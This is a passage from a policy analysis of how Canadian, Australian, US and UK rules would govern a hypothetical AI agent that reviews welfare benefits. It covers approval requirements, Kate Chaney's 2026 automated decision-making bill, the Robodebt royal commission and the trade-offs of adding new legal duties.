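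| Reversibility | Undo where feasible, and an external off switch | Kill switches and fail-safes such as rollbacks | A fail-safe where practicable | Mainly testing and guardrails |
| New rights for affected people | None | None | None, although agencies must offer review and appeal when appropriate | None |

### Which of the six steps would need approval?

The next table applies the Canadian and Australian guides to the benefit-review agent.

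| Step | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the file and tax data | No. Reading changes nothing, but the department should limit what the agent can open. | No, but the agency must limit the agent's access. |
| 2. Infers undeclared earnings | Not if the agent only reports the finding to an official. Probably, if it writes the finding into the file. | Recommended. Agencies should provide human review at decision points. |
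| 3. Emails a request for payslips | Yes. Sending is a change of state, and nobody can reliably recall an email. | Unclear. It depends on whether the agency treats email as a high-impact tool. |
| 4. Suspends the payment | Yes. The impact isn't low. | Recommended, because the tool is high-impact. |
| 5. Records a debt | Yes. The agent updates a record, with a serious effect. | Recommended, for the same reason. |
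| 6. Refers the debt for recovery | Yes. Another body may act on it before anyone can recall it. | Recommended, for the same reason. |

Canada's guide would therefore require approval for steps 3 to 6, which would make the agent a level 2 system on the guide's scale. In effect, the Government of Canada advises departments not to use the benefit-review agent as designed.

Canada's binding directive is looser than the guide. If a department scored the agent's work as two separate systems, the directive might require no human involvement in either. The guide avoids this problem because its approval rule depends on the action, not on a system's score. But a department can depart from the guide more easily than from the directive.

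Australia's "must" criteria don't clearly require approval for any single step. They require more if agencies follow the advice on irreversible actions, because intervening after an email has been sent can't undo it. An agency would then need to hold steps 3 to 6 for approval, or at least delay them long enough for someone to stop them.

An official who spent 30 seconds approving each of 10,000 emails would need about 83 hours. A department could instead have the agent fill in a fixed template, use ordinary software to check the addresses, and have an official read a sample before releasing the whole batch. That would be reasonable for payslip requests but not for suspensions, where the official has to consider each person's circumstances.

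### Better control, but no new rights

These controls can prevent some harm that the older rules miss. If an agent emails a payment demand to the wrong person, there may be no decision to challenge, but under the Canadian guide an official should see the email before it is sent. Limits on tools also help when an agent could stop a payment indirectly, such as by changing an address. A department can remove the agent's permission to edit addresses without having to decide whether an edit counts as a decision.

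A claim that lapses through small delays is harder to catch. Moving a file to another queue or marking it as "waiting" looks low-impact and easy to reverse, so the Canadian exception could let the agent take every such step without approval. The department would have to consider the combined effect of these steps, for example by requiring an official to review any file before delays leave someone without a payment.

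The guides give people affected by an agent no right to insist on any of this. Canada's list of what an agent can do is for its users, who will often be officials. Digital NSW comes closest to considering the affected person. It recommends controls for "contestability" and a "right of reply", as well as records that an agency can export if someone challenges a result, but none of these measures is mandatory. Its checklist for choosing an agent favours tasks that are high-volume, unpredictable and need little human intervention. The benefit-review agent would do well on that checklist, which has no item on how badly a mistake could hurt someone.

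The American memorandum tells agencies to offer human review and appeals, but Vought states that it creates no rights or obligations for the public. Welfare recipients in the US generally have a constitutional right to a hearing before their benefits end, but that right comes from a 1970 Supreme Court judgment, *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

People may still benefit indirectly. A recipient who challenges her suspension has a better chance if the agency kept a log that the agent couldn't alter. The Government of Canada tells departments to preserve records needed for litigation. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies that retire an agent to remove or repurpose its logs. Before doing so, an agency should check that nobody can still appeal against something the agent did.

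## Would the reforms now proposed reach agents?

Giving benefit recipients an enforceable right to the controls in these guides would take legislation. Australia is a useful test case because a royal commission called for a legal framework in 2023, and on 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to create one.

### What Australia has promised

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations about automation. Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider legislating for "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate" (quoted in Kate Chaney MP's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, 2026). People should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain their use of automation in plain language, and outside experts should be able to examine the rules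 and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The government accepted both recommendations but has implemented neither, as Chaney told parliament in a speech reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public between 13 November 2024 and 15 January 2025. Its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises 41 submissions and eight roundtables. People wanted clear explanations, human intervention at suitable stages and few exemptions. Only 20 people answered the survey, so it can't represent the public, but it shows where opinions differ. Eighteen rated the right to ask for a review as very important. Ten wanted stricter rules for automated systems than for humans, eight wanted the same rules, and nobody wanted weaker ones.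 Eleven would let agencies adapt the rules to their needs, while seven wanted one set for every agency.

In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, one of five AI safety priorities described in iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney MP replied in *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026) that the framework must be mandatory. In September the department was still consulting.

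For now, an Australian agency planning an agent has to apply general administrative law, the deeming provisions in particular Acts and the privacy-policy duties that start on 10 December. The federal AI policy is mandatory for agencies but isn't a statute. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) criticises it partly because it leaves out the rules-based software that does most automated decision-making, though that gap doesn't affect agents, which are AI. Under the policy, the agency would have to assess the agent's impact, name an accountable official and list the agent in a register. But the register is internal, and Chaney cites research suggesting that some agencies don't comply with the policy.

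Parliament has widened what computers may decide about disability support. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities, allows computer systems to make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews, this means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the bill passed in August. Older deeming provisions leave it unclear whether a program can be "satisfied" of something on an official's behalf. The new wording could remove much of that doubt, so it would suit an agent better than a clause written for simple calculations. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill needed much better safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review.

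### Chaney's bill

The Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 would not authorise any automation. It would add duties where another law already allows it. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a website that tracks Australia's parliament, has a machine-written summary. According to that summary, the bill covers significant automated administrative action by federal bodies and would:

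- ban unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, the automation of discretionary judgements
- require a risk assessment before an agency automates an action
- give affected people notice and a meaningful explanation
- require that humans can override high-risk automation
- preserve people's routes to review
- create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit them.

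The summary could contain errors, but it closely matches the policy paper Chaney based the bill on. That paper treats a use as potentially high-risk if it significantly affects someone's rights, is very complex or has minimal human oversight. Its example is cancelling a welfare payment. Under its proposal, people affected by high-risk uses would get a quick internal review, then an external review in which a person can remake the decision without rerunning the software.

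The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). As of late November, OPAX listed no votes on the bill and no stage after the start of its second reading on 7 September. The bill has little chance of passing the House of Representatives without the governing Labor Party's support, but the government could still adopt parts of it.

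### The six steps under the bill

In the government's consultation paper, "administrative action" included exercising a power, performing a duty, and failing to do either. The table assumes that the bill uses the term in the same way and that the benefits statute says the agency "may" suspend a payment.

| Step | Would the bill's duties apply? | Could the agent act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the file and tax data | Probably not to this step alone, though the risk assessment should cover it | Yes |
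| 2. Infers undeclared earnings | Probably, because the finding materially influences the suspension | Probably, if an official makes the later decisions |
| 3. Emails a request for payslips | Unclear, because the effect may not be significant | Doubtful, if the email opens an investigation |
| 4. Suspends the payment | Yes, as a high-risk use | No, unless an exception applies |
| 5. Records a debt | Yes, as a high-risk use | Only if the law leaves nothing to judge |
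| 6. Refers the debt for recovery | Probably | No, if the agency can choose whether to pursue the debt |

Whether the ban applies to step 3 depends on what counts as a judgement. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel treats deciding whether to start an investigation as a judgement, so the ban might apply before the agent had done anything to the recipient's payment.

The ban on automating discretion would restrain the agent more than the override would. Chaney's policy paper says a human should check high-risk decisions, but a duty to make an override possible would not require that check. An agency could let the agent suspend 2,000 payments overnight and still comply, because an official could restart any of them in the morning.

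Some of the paper's ideas also suit older software better than agents. Chaney wants agencies to publish "system weights", which in a scoring tool show how much each answer counts. A large language model has billions of weights. They usually belong to the supplier, and the recipient would learn nothing from them about her suspension. She would learn more from the agent's instructions and a list of what it can do.

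The bill could help with a claim that lapses after many small delays, if failing to act counts as an action. It might also cover a demand for money sent to the wrong person, if a court considered the effect significant.

### Widening the meaning of "decision"

The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, would bring more of an agent's work within existing law. In the institute's submission to the government's consultation, Sarah Sacher and Ed Santow (2025) propose a framework that covers both decisions and the process leading to them. It would apply where automation is a material factor and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. Software that only displays information for an official would probably have a trivial influence, but software that generates a key fact the official relies on would probably be material, so the agent's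 inference would be covered even if an official approved the suspension.

The framework would also apply to administrative actions that could systematically affect people's human rights, such as using risk profiles to open investigations. Sacher and Santow accept that a right to a tribunal hearing doesn't suit every such action. They suggest public reporting, independent oversight and open feedback channels instead.

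This approach would let people use existing remedies, including written reasons, tribunals and courts. It would also address a perverse effect of *Pintarich*, in which the Federal Court held that a decision requires a mental process. Sacher and Santow argue that, under this requirement, the more an agency automates a process, the harder it becomes to challenge, which gives agencies a reason to avoid human involvement.

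However, their amendment might not be enough. It would make clear that automation doesn't count against treating something as a decision. But the majority in *Pintarich* found no decision because no official had reached a conclusion about the interest, and that reasoning could also apply to a letter typed by hand. A court could therefore apply the amendment and still look for a mental process. Parliament would do better to say that an outcome produced by an agency's software can be a decision even if no official reached a conclusion.

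That clause still wouldn't let people challenge the agent's inference separately, because *Bond* generally limits review to final decisions. If parliament removed that limit too, and an agent took 40 actions in a case, someone could litigate each one. Most of these remedies would begin only after the payment had stopped.

Another of the institute's proposals would help people who don't know that an agent has wronged them. Agencies would have to monitor their systems for errors and notify everyone affected, and the law would protect people from being held responsible for errors that automation caused.

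### Regulating the system over its life

A legislature could instead regulate the agent from its purchase to its retirement, regardless of how the law classifies its individual steps. Caputo proposes this for the United States, starting with a dossier on each AI system that an agency relies on. The dossier would record, among other things, how well the system works for different groups, whether officials actually use their power to disagree with the system, and what the supplier refuses to disclose.

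After a material change to a model, Caputo would also require the agency to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the change's expected effect. A change could be material because it altered the overall results, the factors behind them, the effect on particular groups or the system's basic design.

An agency should compare individual results as well as totals when it updates an agent's model. Suppose it runs 1,000 old cases through the agent before and after an update, and each version suspends 200 payments. If only 170 of those suspensions are the same, 60 people get a different result even though the total hasn't changed. The agency would then have to check how many results differ when it runs the same version twice, because an agent's results can vary without any update.

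For agents, the trigger should also cover new tools and permissions, such as write access to payment records.

Courts would presume that the technical part of an agency's action was reasonable if the agency had met audit standards and obtained independent verification. This would give agencies a good reason to test their agents. People could still win by identifying a specific flaw, but a benefits recipient whose back pay looked like undeclared earnings might have to find that flaw in a technical file without a lawyer. An agent that was right 99% of the time could pass its audit and still be wrong about her, so courts should never extend the presumption to the facts of an individual case.

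In September 2024, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones introduced a British bill in the House of Lords that took a similar approach. The *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (UK Parliament) provides for impact assessments, transparency records, logging and an independent service for disputes. It would also ban public bodies from buying systems that nobody can scrutinise. Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making* reports that the government had reservations and argued that its data reforms and existing transparency standard already dealt with the bill's concerns. The Conservative opposition suggested that the bill might be too prescriptive, according to a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025).

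The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since called for a broader law covering the whole AI supply chain. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), finds that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Duties on developers would help a benefits agency that rents a language model and can't examine how it works.

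### Limiting each consequential action

A law could also set conditions for particular actions. Canada's guide on agents, which is advisory, asks for a person's approval before most changes to payments and records. Neither Chaney's bill nor the British one takes this approach. The closest legislative proposal is the Human Technology Institute's, which covers some administrative actions and would require systems that staff can interrupt and reverse.

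A benefits statute could, for example, forbid software to stop a payment, record a debt or demand money until an official had approved that action in that case. It could let an agent request payslips without approval if the agency had confirmed the recipient's address. The law might also set a daily limit on each action the agent could take without approval, so that a faulty update affected 50 people rather than 5,000 before someone noticed.

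Like the controls in Canada's guide, these limits would take effect before the harm occurred and would apply whether or not a step counted as a decision. The payment system could enforce them by rejecting any suspension that lacked a recorded approval.

A list of actions would leave gaps, though. An agent might stop a payment indirectly by editing an address, or delay a claim by moving it between queues, without ever taking a listed action. Parliament could close these gaps by requiring approval for anything that left a person with less money, including a failure to renew a payment. That rule would be harder to enforce in software, because the agency would have to predict how connected systems would respond. Approval would also achieve little if officials didn't read the cases.

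For benefits, limits on an agent's actions would probably prevent the most harm, and parliament should start with limits on actions that affect payments and debts. But a recipient would still need something to challenge if an official approved a mistaken suspension, and the agency would need to reassess the agent when its model changed. The other two approaches would meet those needs.

### The case for fewer new rules

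Some people think general administrative law is enough. It already made Robodebt and the automatic cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework unlawful. It applies to any technology, whereas a statute on automation depends on definitions that may soon be out of date. Sacher and Santow also prefer technology-neutral law where possible, although they think parts of it need amending.

Chaney replies that administrative law didn't prevent Robodebt. But officials can ignore a new statute too. The employment department went more than three years without making the Digital Protections Framework that a 2022 act required. An independent auditor with enough money and access may therefore matter more than another list of duties, and Chaney calls independent oversight one of the most important parts of her proposal. The argument for relying on general law is weaker for agents than for officials,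 because *Pintarich* leaves it uncertain whether an agent acting alone makes a decision.

New duties also take time and money. Caputo argues that layers of procedure have made American government slower and harder to understand. In one case, changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Chaney accepts that automation can process routine decisions faster and more consistently than people, and that a large number of requests for review could burden agencies.

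Delaying an agent's launch can hurt the people the rules are meant to protect. Suppose 1,000 people a week apply for an emergency payment and officials take three weeks to answer. An agent that could only approve clear cases, and passed the rest to officials, might pay 700 of them the same day. Four weeks of extra paperwork before launch would then leave 2,800 people waiting three weeks longer than necessary. An agency should still test such an agent, but the agent doesn't need the safeguards required for one that can suspend payments.

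A general ban on automated discretion could fail to allow for this difference. The ban in Chaney's bill would also stop an agent from extending a deadline in a recipient's favour, unless the bill's exceptions covered it. Sacher and Santow would allow automated discretion only in exceptional circumstances that justify it on human rights grounds, and that exception might also be too narrow. An explicit exception for choices in a person's favour would solve the problem.
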